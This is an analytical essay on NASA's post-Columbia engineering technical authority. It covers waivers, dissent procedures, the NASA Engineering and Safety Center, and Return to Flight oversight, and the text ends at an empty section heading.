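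The technical fellows took over some of the discipline warrant holders' work. NASA wanted a leading specialist in each of about two dozen fields, including software, structures, propulsion and human factors, and planned to pay the fellows about as much as its executives. Candidates needed an advanced degree, published work and a record of technical leadership. The fellows would keep standards consistent across the centers, run workshops, and advise the chief engineer and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), a separately funded body that tests and analyzes problems for programs.

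The fellows would not hold technical authority. If a fellow in another state could refuse a waiver, the center's engineers would again share responsibility for the decision with someone outside their chain of command, an arrangement Griffin wanted to end. Fellows who only advise may also find it easier to be candid, because they do not have to defend their own earlier approvals. But a program can listen to the best specialist in the agency and then get a waiver from somebody else.

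### Whether the centers should hold the authority

Griffin (2013) wrote *The Role of Governance* as Administrator, several years before NASA put it online. He supported an independent technical line of command, arguing that if NASA did not separate it from the programs, either cost and schedule or the engineers' wish for perfection would always win. His objection was therefore to where O'Keefe's NASA had put the authority. He wanted NASA's own engineers to be "clearly responsible and accountable" for the systems they worked on.

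Under the warrant system, a center's engineers might design and analyze a part while a warrant holder elsewhere decided whether it met the requirement. If the part failed, the engineers could point to the warrant holder's approval, and the warrant holder could point to the engineers' analysis. The redesign gave both the engineering work and the approval decision to the organization that knew the hardware best. The Columbia board had admired a similar arrangement at Naval Reactors. Scolese, who had begun his career in the Navy's nuclear submarine program, wrote in *Developing Engineering Excellence for Programs and Projects at NASA* (2013) that engineering needed a strong, independent voice, and that NASA could not sacrifice that independence to schedules and budgets.

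The centers also had far more engineers than the warrant system did, which would reduce the risk of a bottleneck. A program manager might find it harder to ignore a center director than a single specialist with a warrant.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Griffin had asked for advice on technical authority, came to support the new model. Its *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) listed the model among the advances under Griffin that NASA should preserve. In the same report, the panel found that people at shuttle meetings now disagreed openly and that managers welcomed the disagreement, but it worried that some programs were making decisions before they had the data to support them. Wallace's praise from April 2005 also cannot settle whether the new model worked, because he was talking about the warrant system that Griffin then dismantled.

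The main argument against the redesign is that centers need work from programs. In September 2005, Griffin told Government Executive that NASA's plans and budgets had left 2,000 civil servants without an assigned job, and that layoffs in the hundreds by the next summer were not unlikely. Some centers were short of work, which gave their directors a strong reason to keep program managers happy, even though the directors no longer reported to the mission directorates. Separate pay for the engineer who reviews a waiver does not remove this pressure, because the engineer's colleagues may depend on the same program and the engineer's promotion depends on the center.

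There is also a risk that engineers will approve their own organization's work. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written after the redesign, addresses this risk with the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work." That rule stops engineers from approving waivers for parts they designed, but it does less to help an engineer who has to tell a colleague or supervisor that an analysis is not good enough.

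The warrant system had not fully solved this problem. In early 2006, the chief engineer of SOFIA, a NASA telescope that flew in a converted jetliner, also held the program's system warrant. Cowing (2006), in *SOFIA's Engineer Contradicts Claims by Griffin and Cleave*, published a memo in which this engineer raised the program's technical issues directly with Scolese after a congressional hearing. The engineer spoke up despite holding both jobs, but the case shows that warrant holders could already be much closer to a program than the Columbia board had intended.

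Griffin's redesign probably made the technical authority better informed and less likely to be overwhelmed. It also made an engineer's objection depend more on the center's support. If a program appealed a refusal, the center director had to decide whether to keep supporting the engineer and delay a program that employed many of the center's other staff.

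## Checks and balances between program, engineering and safety

In April 2006, while the centers were still taking over from the warrant holders, Griffin emailed NASA's executives to explain who would have to certify what before a flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation. The program manager would certify that the vehicle met them, and safety and mission assurance would certify that the manager had complied. The Administrator could then rely on three independent statements.

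Any of the three could be wrong while the others were right. Columbia's wing panels, for example, were required to withstand only a tiny impact. A program manager could truthfully have certified that the panels met that requirement, and a safety officer confirmed it, while foam kept coming off the tank. Under Griffin's scheme, the technical authority would have had to say whether the requirement itself was strong enough.

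Griffin also said that a program manager could not change the budget, the critical requirements for safe operation, or schedule dates that others had set. A manager who could not meet all three would have to cut part of the mission or ask for relief, so programs would still have a strong reason to seek waivers.

A few weeks later Griffin sent a second email, because some engineering and center managers had come to believe they owned every requirement, including what a mission should achieve. He told them they could argue about a mission's performance, but the program side would decide unless the Administrator's office overruled it. NASA calls the side that runs programs its programmatic authority, and the side that runs the centers, engineering and safety its institutional authority. The two lines of authority meet only at the Administrator's office.

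NASA put the scheme into NPR 7120.5D, its rules for managing space flight programs, in March 2007 and has revised those rules several times since. It reissued them as an interim directive in December 2024 (NASA, 2024). The principles behind them are in NPD 1000.0 (NASA, 2020), a governance handbook that NASA amended in December 2023. Both documents have passed their expiry dates, but NASA kept using NPR 7120.5 after the interim directive's expiry date of December 9, 2025. Two weeks later, NASA's Ames center put into effect a rule on how project managers can request relief from NPR 7120.5's requirements.

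### Who holds technical authority

NASA has three technical authorities, each under a senior official at headquarters.

| | Engineering | Safety and mission assurance | Health and medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Design processes, specifications and engineering standards | Safety, reliability and quality | Crew health and human performance |
| Senior official | Chief engineer | Chief of safety and mission assurance | Chief health and medical officer |
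| Path from the Administrator | Through the associate administrator | Through the associate administrator | Direct |
| Holders below headquarters | Center directors, then program and project chief engineers | Center directors, then program and project safety officers | Selected individuals at the centers |

Each holder of technical authority has a formal delegation that traces back to the Administrator. NASA pays them from funds that the programs do not control, and center managers sign the performance reviews of those at the centers. A program manager therefore cannot cut a chief engineer's salary or write a bad review after a refusal.

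Under NPR 7120.5, a center director appoints a program's chief engineer with the approval of NASA's chief engineer, and the program manager must concur. This requirement is practical, since the program's chief engineer leads its design and development work and has to deal with the manager every day. But it also lets the manager turn down a candidate who has a reputation for saying no.

Under NPR 7120.5, a program's chief engineer must get agreement from an independent specialist in the technology before relaxing a technical requirement that came from the program's own design work. The rule is meant to keep chief engineers from judging their own designs.

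Most of the people who know the hardware best hold no technical authority, so an engineer who finds a problem usually has to persuade someone else to refuse approval. NASA's *Technical Authority* (2007), a training presentation, explained that engineers and safety staff paid by a program could have expertise and influence but not formal authority. According to NASA's notes for a briefing on its safety process, the same applied to a project's lead safety officer if the project paid that person's salary.

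NASA's early rules also tried to keep center directors out of some disputes. Large programs involve several centers, and a director might favor their own center in a dispute with another. For these programs, headquarters delegated authority directly to the centers' engineering and safety directors. The 2024 text sends engineering and safety authority through the center directors, with headquarters approving or advising on the main appointments. This gives more influence to the center directors, whose centers need work from the programs.

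### Waivers and the risk that remains

The organization that set a requirement decides whether to waive it, unless it has formally delegated that decision. The delegation must preserve the separation between the programmatic and institutional sides. The program must explain why it wants the waiver, evaluate the risk and tell the next level of management about the request. Under NPD 1000.0, that level can agree with the decision or overrule it.

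In its 2007 guidance, NASA used the example of a pressure vessel to show the limits of a program's discretion. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agency standard requires the vessel to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and the project raises the figure to 2 because it thinks the technology is risky. The project could later return to 1.5 by itself, but it would need the technical authority's approval to go down to 1.4.

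The 2024 rules are stricter. They make the institutional side responsible for technical requirements that arise from a program's design, so the project could no longer drop its extra margin on its own. This matters because a new vehicle may need many technical requirements that no agency standard covers.

Granting a waiver and accepting the residual risk are separate decisions. Under NPR 7120.5, the responsible technical authorities must formally concur on residual risks to safety and mission success, and the safety organization must also agree if the risk is to people or valuable hardware. If a flight puts people in danger, the crew must also consent to the risk and the manager must accept it.

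Letting official representatives consent for the crew is practical when a program makes hundreds of decisions before a flight, but the influence of an astronaut's doubts may then depend on how strongly someone else presents them. Although the consent rule has no procedure for overriding a refusal, the representatives work for NASA, and their chain of command also leads to the Administrator.

### How formal dissent works

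Anyone on a NASA team can use formal dissent, which NASA called the "dissenting opinion" process until 2020. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or explicitly request a formal dissent. NASA (2013) traced both technical authority and the protection of dissenting opinions to the Columbia board's findings.

The two sides in a disagreement write down the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and what they recommend. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above it. If time is short, they can argue the case in person and write it up afterward. Management must give the dissenter its decision in writing, and the dissenter can appeal one level at a time as far as the Administrator. A center director can ask for a faster route to the Administrator.

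NPD 1000.0 requires a dissent to have a clear and sound rationale and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition." Engineers whose main complaint is that they lack information could find that test difficult to meet. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing could not show that it had a hole without them. They could still have given a clear rationale, that the foam might have done fatal damage and the pictures might reveal it. But a manager who wanted proof of danger could use the policy's wording to dismiss such a dissent.

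NPR 7120.5 allows a program manager to "proceed at risk" during a dispute, even when the dissent comes from a technical authority, if the manager considers this best for the program and the next level of management on both sides knows about it. This is sensible when ordering parts for a disputed design, for example, because the program can throw the parts away if it loses the dispute. A launch is different because nobody can undo it. The rule calls for resolving a dispute before acting "whenever possible," but it does not make a specific exception for launches.

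### A valve that leaks too early

In an invented case, a propellant valve on a crew capsule will open and close 100 times during a flight. A NASA engineering standard requires such valves to last four times as many cycles as the mission needs, so this one must last 400. Engineers test three valves, and all start to leak at around 250. A better seal would delay the launch by four months. The program manager thinks 2.5 times the expected use is plenty and requests a waiver.

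The program's chief engineer sends the request to the office that set the standard, or to whoever now holds its power to grant waivers. Under NASA's 2007 guidance, the answer must represent the engineering organization rather than one person's opinion, so the chief engineer consults the center's valve specialists and perhaps other centers or the NESC. The engineers must settle any disagreements among themselves before they reply.

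They refuse the waiver because nobody knows why the seals are wearing out and only three valves were tested. If one valve in five would leak before 100 cycles, a test of three would still miss the problem about half the time.

This refusal binds the program, which can accept it, withdraw the request or appeal. If the program withdrew the request, the manager would still not have permission to fly with the valve as it is, but the program might find another way to comply, such as changing the flight plan so that the valve opened only 60 times. Four times 60 is 240, so the valve would then meet the standard. The engineers might still worry about the seals, but there would be no waiver request for them to refuse.

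Suppose the flight plan cannot change and the manager appeals. The dispute might first go to the manager's superior and the center's engineering director. If the engineering director thinks 250 cycles is enough, the waiver can go through without the Administrator hearing about it, although the chief engineer could continue to dissent. If the two officials disagree, the dispute moves up both lines to the head of the mission directorate and NASA's chief engineer, and finally to the Administrator.

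The Administrator might side with the program, but would then have to explain the decision to the engineers. The program would still need the safety organization to accept the remaining risk and the crew or its representatives to consent to it. Either could refuse and start another dispute.

### Whether a technical authority can block a launch

A technical authority can block a launch by objecting to it, but only until a higher official decides. The Administrator hears the final appeal and can overrule any technical authority, so none has a binding veto. The effect of an objection before that decision depends on what the engineer is objecting to.

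| The engineer's action | What the program manager can do | Type of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to waive an engineering standard | Comply, withdraw the request or appeal | Appealable objection |
| Refuses to concur on residual risk | Reduce the risk or appeal | Appealable objection |
| Dissents from another program decision | Proceed at risk while the dispute continues | Weaker than an appealable objection |

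The second row depends on how one reads NPR 7120.5. It requires the technical authority's concurrence but also gives managers a general power to proceed at risk. The better reading is that a manager cannot use the general power to get around a specific requirement, since the requirement would otherwise have little effect. NASA could remove the doubt by stating that nobody may launch while a technical authority withholds a required concurrence.

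The Columbia board left a gap for cases where a vehicle meets every written requirement but still worries an engineer. The rule on residual risk also fills much of that gap. An engineer who is a technical authority can now refuse to concur if the concern involves a residual risk to safety or mission success. But the engineer first has to get the program to treat the concern as a residual risk, and a manager who thinks the matter is closed may resist.

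In 2007, NASA's chief of safety had a more direct power. In an extreme case, the chief could suspend any operation that posed an unacceptable risk to people, property or the mission, and argue the case afterward. NASA stressed in its training presentation that technical authority did not reduce this power. But the chief also worked under the Administrator, so even this was not a binding veto.

### The chief engineer's second job

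On May 22, 2026, Administrator Jared Isaacman announced a reorganization that changed who hears these appeals. Associate administrator Amit Kshatriya also became chief engineer, according to NASA Watch's *NASA Announces Realignment To Accelerate Mission Delivery*, which reproduced the agency's announcement. The mission directorates began reporting directly to Isaacman, while the center directors continued to report to Kshatriya. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported that three of the nine centers with civil service staff had new directors.

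This separates the two lines more clearly on the organization chart. Kshatriya oversees the centers and engineering, the mission directorates run the programs, and both report to the Administrator. NASA said the change would ensure "continuity and autonomy in critical engineering decisions." A program may find it harder to ignore a chief engineer who is also one of the agency's most senior managers.

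However, under the 2024 rules, the associate administrator also approves the high-level requirements for each program and normally chairs the council that oversees whether programs are meeting their commitments. Kshatriya also gave the final "go" for Artemis II in April, before becoming chief engineer. If Kshatriya does the same for Artemis III, the head of the engineering authority will also approve the launch. Combining the jobs also removes a step from the appeal in the valve case. Previously, the engineers could have taken their argument from the chief engineer to the associate administrator, who might have seen it differently.

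Kshatriya is also working to keep Artemis on schedule. *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026) contains a September 20 message in which Isaacman told staff that he, Kshatriya and two others were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get late valves and actuators back on schedule. If one of those valves failed its test, Kshatriya would hear the engineers' appeal after personally working to get the valve delivered on time. Pushing a supplier to deliver sooner is still different from pushing an engineer to approve a bad valve, and earlier delivery could leave more time for testing.

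Two other officials might provide some independence. NASA lists Nathan Vassberg as chief of safety and mission assurance, a separate post, but under the 2024 rules its authority also passes through the associate administrator. *NASA Names Astronaut Christina Koch Acting Deputy Chief Engineer* (Dodson, 2026) announced that Koch, who flew on Artemis II, would start on November 1. Kshatriya could leave disputed waivers to Koch, but she would still be deciding them for her own superior.

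### Should one person have the last word?

Griffin believed that NASA's top management should settle the most serious disputes. When lower-level officials could not agree on a shuttle launch in 2006, the appeal reached him, and he cited this as proof that the system had worked well. The case shows that an objection could reach the Administrator, but not whether he then made a good decision.

The best argument for a single decision-maker applies after launch. NASA can usually delay a launch, but once a crew is in orbit in a damaged spacecraft, waiting is also a choice and may be the more dangerous one. If one engineer could veto the return and another could veto staying in orbit, both options would be blocked. Someone has to choose between them, even if both are bad, and it helps to know in advance who that is.

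Engineers can also be wrong, or ask for more certainty than any test could provide. If nobody could overrule a refusal, one mistaken specialist could ground a program indefinitely. Delays can create risks too, for example if a crew on the space station is waiting to return to Earth.

These arguments justify having someone who can settle a dispute, but that person does not have to be responsible for the schedule, as the Administrator is. In the same September message, Isaacman wrote that NASA was "committed to driving outcomes to meet timelines" and presented the return to the Moon as a race with China. The Columbia board had objected to letting a program manager trade safety for time. An appeal to the Administrator gives that decision to someone with a broader view and more to lose from an accident, but who may want the launch just as much.

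Two questions reach the Administrator together, and it would help to separate them. In the valve case, the engineers and the program disagree about how likely the seal is to leak, a technical question that the Administrator has no special ability to answer. They may also disagree about whether the flight is worth that chance of a leak, which the head of a public agency has a much better claim to decide. NASA could let the Administrator accept a risk that the engineers consider too high, but require the Administrator to use their estimate of it. The Administrator could then launch over their objection, but could not justify the launch by deciding that the valve was safer than they thought.

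NASA could also make refusals to approve a launch harder to overrule without making them absolute. Its rules require an official who overrules someone to explain the decision to that person and to the people above them in the chain of command. When the Administrator overrules someone, nobody at NASA is higher up to receive the explanation. Requiring the Administrator to send Congress written reasons before the launch would preserve the power to overrule but discourage using it to meet a launch date.

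Counting the appeals that engineers win and lose would not show how well the present system works. A program's chief engineer who expects the Administrator to side with the program may decide that refusing a waiver is not worth the trouble and sign it. NASA's records would then show that engineering had agreed.

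## The NASA Engineering and Safety Center, expertise without the power to decide

An engineer who refuses a waiver is more likely to win the appeal with good evidence. In the invented valve case, the engineers had tested only three valves. If one in five valves would leak too early, testing three would miss the problem about half the time, while testing 30 would miss it only about one time in 800. The program might not have the money to test 30 valves, or might not want to wait for the results.

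The NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) does this kind of work. It is an independent technical resource with its own experts and money. It can test, analyze and report on a program's problem, but it does not decide for the program. It does not sign waivers and, as NASA now describes it, cannot stop a launch. A technical authority may know much less about the valve than the NESC does, but the program needs the authority's agreement. The NESC could report how often the seals leak, and the program's chief engineer would then decide whether to refuse the waiver.

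### A safety center announced before the Columbia board reported

NASA announced the NESC in 2003, before the Columbia board published its recommendations, and based it at Langley Research Center in Virginia. Its director, Ralph Roe, reported to the head of Langley, while NASA's chief of safety set its policy. According to SpaceNews, O'Keefe said the center would have the "capacity and authority to have direct operational influence on any agency mission."

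The Columbia board did not think the new center was the technical authority it wanted. In September 2003, Gehman told the House Committee on Science that the center "does not match up exactly" with the board's recommendation, and that NASA had not yet agreed on a charter for it. Widnall saw it as something like a research organization for safety, and thought it could exist alongside the authority the board had proposed, which would take part in operations. Boehlert wanted this on the record so that NASA could not point to the center at Langley and say it had solved the problem.

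On paper, though, the NESC soon had more power than a research organization. NASA's management plan that November (NASA, 2003) let the NESC attach a condition to a program's next milestone, and only the NESC could agree to lift it. For a critical safety issue, the NESC could issue a "Stop Work" notice, which would last until the program's own board was satisfied and the NESC's representative agreed. In Aviation Week's *NASA safety center can halt milestones or stop flights, director says*, Roe said of this power, "We can impose that on a program."

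Under the same plan, the NESC's representatives had no vote at flight readiness reviews and could only request action. The plan also had no procedure for dealing with a manager who ignored a "Stop Work" notice.

Later descriptions present the NESC as an adviser. By June 2005, the NESC provided technical assessments while the technical authority in the chief engineer's office dealt with waivers, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), an outside panel that checked NASA's preparations for flying again. Michael Gilbert, one of the NESC's original engineers, said in NASA's *A Look Back*, published for the center's fifteenth anniversary, "It's not that the NESC has the final say." He said its job was to make sure that the people who did have the final say understood the risks.

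### How an assessment works

Under the 2003 plan, NASA's chief engineer, its chief of safety, center directors and programs could all ask for a study. Any employee could also submit a concern through a website, anonymously if they wished. The NESC could start work without a request, and it placed a chief engineer at each center to attend program meetings and look for problems. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing could have taken their concern to that chief engineer without first persuading the mission management team.

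A review board chaired by the NESC's director ranked the requests by likelihood and consequence. If a problem involved several fields, a principal engineer put together a team from NASA's centers, other agencies, universities and industry. The Aerospace Corporation, one of three organizations the Columbia board used as models, has supplied experts for these teams over the past two decades.

The team wrote a plan, briefed the program and carried out its tests and analysis. The review board examined the work along the way and had to approve the report before the NESC released it. The NESC could also inspect part of a program at short notice, even if nobody had found a fault there. After such an inspection, the program had a chance to correct any problems before the NESC published the results.

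Each team had to look for dissenting opinions and record in its report how it had dealt with them. This requirement is more demanding than NASA's formal dissent process, which begins only when someone asks for it. A specialist who disagreed with the team's conclusion could get the disagreement on paper without starting a separate dispute.

Reports went to the official who had asked for the study, such as the chief engineer or a center director. NASA also posted the results of the first four studies on its websites, according to a SpaceNews copy of its announcement. Publishing a report makes it harder for managers to claim later that they did not know about the problem, though it does not force a program to follow the report.

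Most team members were on loan from their usual engineering jobs. The NESC paid for their time, but they returned to those jobs afterward and might then have to work with the people they had assessed. Dulac and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the warrant system's trusted agents. The plan did guard against one conflict of interest. If a program borrowed NESC experts to help solve a problem, those experts could not also take part in an independent assessment of it.

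### Money, staff and workload

By May 2004, the NESC had about 60 full-time staff and up to 200 part-time experts for individual cases, according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). NASA's safety office originally funded the NESC, but the funding later moved to the Office of the Chief Engineer. NASA's budget text for 2021, reproduced in Stratvocate's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, listed the NESC under the heading "Agency Technical Authority."

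Separate funding protects the NESC from a program manager who dislikes its findings, but makes it dependent on the chief engineer. If the money still follows the same route, it now passes through an office headed by Kshatriya, who is also trying to keep Artemis on schedule, so the separate funding offers less protection.

*Purpose, Principles, and Challenges of the NASA Engineering and Safety Center* (Gilbert, 2016) reports that the NESC had conducted or started more than 600 studies and projects by May 2016. *The Role of NASA Engineering & Safety Center (NESC)* later put the number of completed assessments at nearly 1,000. Slightly more than half of the NESC's work in its first four years concerned the shuttle and the space station. It has since helped the Air Force and Navy with fighter aircraft, advised Chile on rescuing 33 trapped miners, and worked on Boeing's Starliner capsule and the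 Artemis II heat shield. It was still publishing technical bulletins in November 2026, according to NASA's *Latest NESC News*.

### Two early assessments

The NESC's first team, formed in November 2003, studied the CALIPSO satellite. The manufacturer had used mechanical fittings to contain highly toxic propellant, where NASA would normally have used welds, and the team had to judge the risk of a leak. It drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and then checked whether the manufacturer had taken precautions against each cause during construction.

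According to *A Look Back*, the assessment gave NASA and the CALIPSO program the data they needed to decide whether the mission was safe to fly. *A Look Back* does not report whether the team's findings led to changes in the satellite, so the case is better evidence of how the NESC works than of how much influence it has.

Another team investigated the protective coating on the front edges of the shuttle's wings, the part of the orbiter where foam had struck Columbia. The coating was not sticking as well as it should to the material underneath. Tim Wilson, who later became the NESC's director, recalled that "the answer was not obvious" and that the team had to work through a great deal of data. The assessment led to better ways of inspecting the wing without damaging it.

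Gilbert and Wilson's colleagues sometimes disagreed with a program about whether a vehicle was ready to launch. The NESC could take such a disagreement to NASA's chief engineer and then to the Administrator. *A Look Back* calls these cases uncommon and treats them as proof that the system worked. They might be uncommon because programs usually fixed problems early, or because the NESC avoided disputes it expected to lose.

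### The request to stand down

Before Discovery flew in July 2005, NASA began developing more than 20 computer models to help estimate the risks of the flight. The debris models, linked in sequence, estimated what might come off the external tank, how the pieces would move through the air, where they would hit, whether they would damage the orbiter's thermal protection, and what that damage would do.

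An error in one model carried over into the next. If five models each overestimated by 50 percent and their errors multiplied, the combined estimate would be more than seven times the true value. The real uncertainty was far larger. When the program presented its first combined results in September 2004, it admitted that they could be wrong by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in either direction.

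Roe formally asked for a stand-down, a pause to evaluate the completed models. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) wrote in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that his request "was ignored." These seven task group members wrote separately from the rest and strongly criticized how NASA had managed the return to flight. The program might have described the episode differently.

Their account does show why the models needed checking. Early analysis suggested that the wing panels could survive an impact of 1,500 foot-pounds, and NASA made that figure a requirement for the tank. Tests on real panels later showed that the panels could not reliably withstand anything close to that, but NASA had already modified tanks to meet the old figure. An early enough outside review could have caught this kind of mistake.

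The NESC and other organizations later carried out limited reviews. According to Crippen and colleagues, the NESC examined some of the assumptions but mainly checked whether each model's output could feed into the next. It did not work out how the uncertainties combined, so managers still could not tell how far to trust the final answer. The NESC's independence had not ensured a thorough enough review.

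Roe asked for a pause, although the 2003 plan seemed to let him order one. NASA may have withdrawn that power by then, or Roe may have thought that doubts about a model did not count as a critical safety issue. The program could ignore a request without appealing or explaining itself to anyone. If Geveden had shared Roe's concern while serving as chief engineer, he could have refused to sign the certificate of flight readiness until someone had checked the models, and the program would have had to respond.

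### Does advice work better without power?

The main argument for keeping the NESC advisory is that people may be more open with an expert who cannot block their launch. A project engineer who is unsure about a test result has less to lose by showing it to the NESC than to the person who will decide on the waiver. An advisory NESC also leaves the program responsible for its own safety. NASA wrote in its answers to common questions about the NESC that the center did not relieve program managers of that responsibility.

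However, the NESC's history suggests that its competence mattered more than its lack of power in its early relations with programs. Wilson said that programs "weren't quick to trust us because we didn't have a track record." Shuttle managers in particular doubted that outsiders could learn the vehicle's systems fast enough to help. They gained confidence after an NESC specialist in power and avionics quickly gave them useful answers on a major problem. A technical authority with equally good engineers might have won their confidence too.

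Wilson also said that the NESC had become more collaborative, and that programs were more likely to act on an assessment's recommendations if they had been involved in it. That is plausible, since a program can correct a team's misunderstandings early and plan for the changes it may have to make. But Wilson was describing the success of the organization he ran. A team may also soften its conclusions if it wants the program's cooperation on the next study.

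Gilbert argues that in both shuttle accidents, the managers who made the final launch decisions did not know about technical disagreements lower down. The NESC is well suited to that problem because it can investigate a disagreement and take the result directly to senior managers. It is less useful when those managers already understand the objection and want to launch anyway. In that case, the engineers need someone whose agreement the managers must have before launching.

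The best evidence would be a record of what programs did with the NESC's recommendations. The 2003 plan called for measures of the center's effectiveness, but the published totals count studies, not adopted recommendations. Even an adoption rate could mislead. If a program accepted 95 of 100 recommendations but rejected the only five that would have delayed a launch, the rate would look excellent even though the NESC had failed to influence the decisions where its independence mattered most.

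NASA could learn more by requiring programs to answer each safety recommendation in writing and send a copy to the technical authority. The NESC would remain an adviser, but a chief engineer would see every rejected recommendation before agreeing to the remaining risk. Under that rule, the shuttle program could still have turned down Roe's request, but someone would have had to sign the refusal and give a reason.

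## Outside oversight of the return to flight

Roe and the warrant holders all worked for NASA, so the Administrator could overrule or reassign any of them. As NASA prepared to fly the shuttle again, outside oversight came from people it did not command: a temporary task group, a standing safety panel, and Congress with its auditors. None of them had a vote in the launch decision.

### What each body could do

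O'Keefe chartered the Return to Flight Task Group in July 2003 to assess how NASA was carrying out the Columbia board's recommendations. Two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, led it. In *Statement of Lieutenant General Thomas Stafford*, Stafford (2004) told a Senate committee that the group had 26 members from industry, universities and government. No voting member was a NASA employee, but the Administrator appointed them all and NASA paid the group's costs. The group could request documents, visit sites, hold public meetings and publish its findings. In its final report, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) called its work "strictly advisory" and said that NASA did not need its approval to fly.

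People also moved from the task group to the organization it was judging. Cantrell, the retired admiral, left the group in June 2004 to become deputy chief engineer for the technical authority. A year later, his former colleagues voted on the plan he had been helping to carry out.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had a firmer legal basis. Congress created it after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, and it reports to both Congress and the Administrator. The panel reviews safety studies and plans that NASA refers to it, and advises on hazards and standards. In 2005 it had nine members. The Administrator appointed them for two years and reaffirmed them each year. The panel met four times a year and had no full-time investigators.

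Congress had far more power, since it could cut NASA's budget or pass a law to ground the shuttle, but in practice it mostly held hearings. The U.S. Senate's *NASA's Space Shuttle Program* (2004) records one on September 8, 2004, at which O'Keefe and Stafford testified. Congress's auditors could examine NASA and recommend changes, but NASA could decline, as it had with the 1990 recommendation to fund safety staff centrally.

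### How the task group reached its verdicts

The Columbia board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. For each of the 15, the task group had to decide whether NASA had met its "intent." The group was not supposed to judge whether the recommendation was wise or whether NASA had chosen the best way to carry it out. One member compared the job to an umpire calling balls and strikes.

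When NASA thought it had done enough, it sent the group a closure package that described what it had done, how it had verified the work and what remained open. The program manager and the chief of safety signed the package. One of the group's three panels examined it, and the full group then discussed it in public and voted. Members also attended NASA's reviews and asked former members of the Columbia board what they had meant.

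Even so, members of the Return to Flight Task Group disagreed about the "intent" of the Columbia board's call for a "practicable capability" to repair the shuttle's heat protection in orbit. They agreed on the state of NASA's repair techniques. Most thought NASA had failed to meet the recommendation, because none of the techniques had been fully certified and they could not fix all the damage that might occur. A minority thought a technique counted if astronauts could perform it and tests had shown that it could survive re-entry.

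NASA often delivered its paperwork late. The group canceled a public meeting in March 2005 because it had too few documents to judge anything. The final packages on the external tank and on strengthening the orbiter arrived during its last meeting, on June 27. The group voted that afternoon and gave Griffin its summary the next morning. Members had followed both projects for nearly two years, but they had only hours to check NASA's final case on two of the most important recommendations.

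### Twelve met and three not met

The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) reported that NASA had met the intent of 12 recommendations and had not fully met three:

- **Stopping debris from the external tank.** NASA had removed the foam ramp that doomed Columbia, but the tank could still shed pieces that might cripple an orbiter.
- **Strengthening the orbiter against impacts.** NASA had made some improvements but dropped its long-term plan after President Bush decided to retire the shuttle by 2010.
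- **Inspecting and repairing the heat protection in orbit.** NASA could now inspect it well, but it could not reliably repair it.

The group's technical panel had recommended passing NASA on the first two, but the full group outvoted it.

NASA met 12 of the 15 return-to-flight recommendations, but that count overstates its progress. One of the 12 concerned digital photographs of shuttle parts, and another concerned the definition of debris at Kennedy Space Center. The three it missed were meant to keep foam from hitting the orbiter, help the orbiter survive a hit, and let the crew repair the damage. The task group nevertheless said that missing them did not mean the shuttle was unsafe, and it left the judgment about safety to NASA.

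In *Statement From NASA Administrator Griffin on the Final Public Meeting*, Griffin welcomed "different points of view" and said he expected a healthy debate at the flight readiness review. NASA formally accepted the remaining risk, and Discovery launched on July 26, four weeks after the group delivered its summary. Nobody at NASA had to overrule the group's "not met" finding before launching, so it had less force than an objection that could be appealed.

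### Approving a plan for the technical authority

One of the 12 recommendations, R9.1-1, called for a detailed plan to set up the technical authority and an independent safety organization, and to strengthen the office that integrated the parts of the shuttle. The Columbia board asked only for a plan because it expected the shuttle to fly again fairly soon and did not want a major reorganization to delay it. The return to flight took longer than expected, which gave NASA time to start making the changes, so the Return to Flight Task Group reviewed those too, although it based its verdict on the plan.

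The group found the warrant system "fully consistent" with what the Columbia board had wanted, because the power to approve waivers now belonged to a chief engineer outside every program. But it had several reservations. NASA had not finished dividing responsibilities between warrant holders and the safety office, and some warrant holders would not be in place before the launch. Some safety staff resented losing authority over standards and waivers. The centers argued that they could manage technical authority better than headquarters, an argument that prevailed when Griffin later redesigned the system. These disputes had delayed the plan until November 2004, which caused confusion about roles just before the launch date then planned.

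NASA had openly rejected part of the recommendation on safety staff. The Columbia board wanted headquarters to have direct authority over safety staff, but NASA kept them under the center directors and instead gave headquarters more say over appointments and performance reviews. The task group acknowledged that this was "intentionally not consistent" with the Columbia board's intent, but still ruled that NASA had met the intent of R9.1-1 as a whole. That ruling is hard to defend, because R9.1-1 asked for a plan to create the safety organization the Columbia board had described.

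The group also gave NASA too much credit for changing who controlled safety funding. It wrote that NASA had taken decisions about this funding away from the shuttle program. But according to NASA's own figures, a few pages earlier in the same report, the program still controlled about 70 percent of it. This was a real improvement from about 99 percent, and most of the money still under the program's control paid for safety work by contractors.

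Reviewers can tell from a plan who will have authority, who will pay them and whether the arrangement matches what investigators asked for. They have to see the plan in operation to learn whether a warrant holder will refuse a waiver two days before launch, and whether senior managers will support the refusal. The task group recognized this, writing that it would take time to see whether the technical authority was robust enough to last. Griffin began replacing the warrant system within months.

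Hardware was easier to judge. The device that caught bolts when the boosters separated was supposed to withstand 1.4 times its expected load, but tests after the accident showed it could withstand only 0.956 times. NASA redesigned it and tested the new version before the flight.

NASA could also have tested the technical authority by rehearsing a dispute. The task group had already seen rehearsal help the mission management team. In March 2005 the team practiced responding to serious damage in orbit. The person running the exercise was satisfied, but the group's observers thought the team had avoided the hardest choice, between bringing the crew home in a repaired orbiter and sheltering them on the space station until a rescue. NASA ran another exercise, in which the team compared the risks much more thoroughly before choosing to bring the crew home. In a similar exercise for the technical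 authority, NASA could have given a warrant holder a doubtful waiver request close to a launch date, then followed the refusal up to the Administrator. This would not have reproduced the pressure of a real launch, but it might have exposed the confusion over roles.

### The seven dissenters

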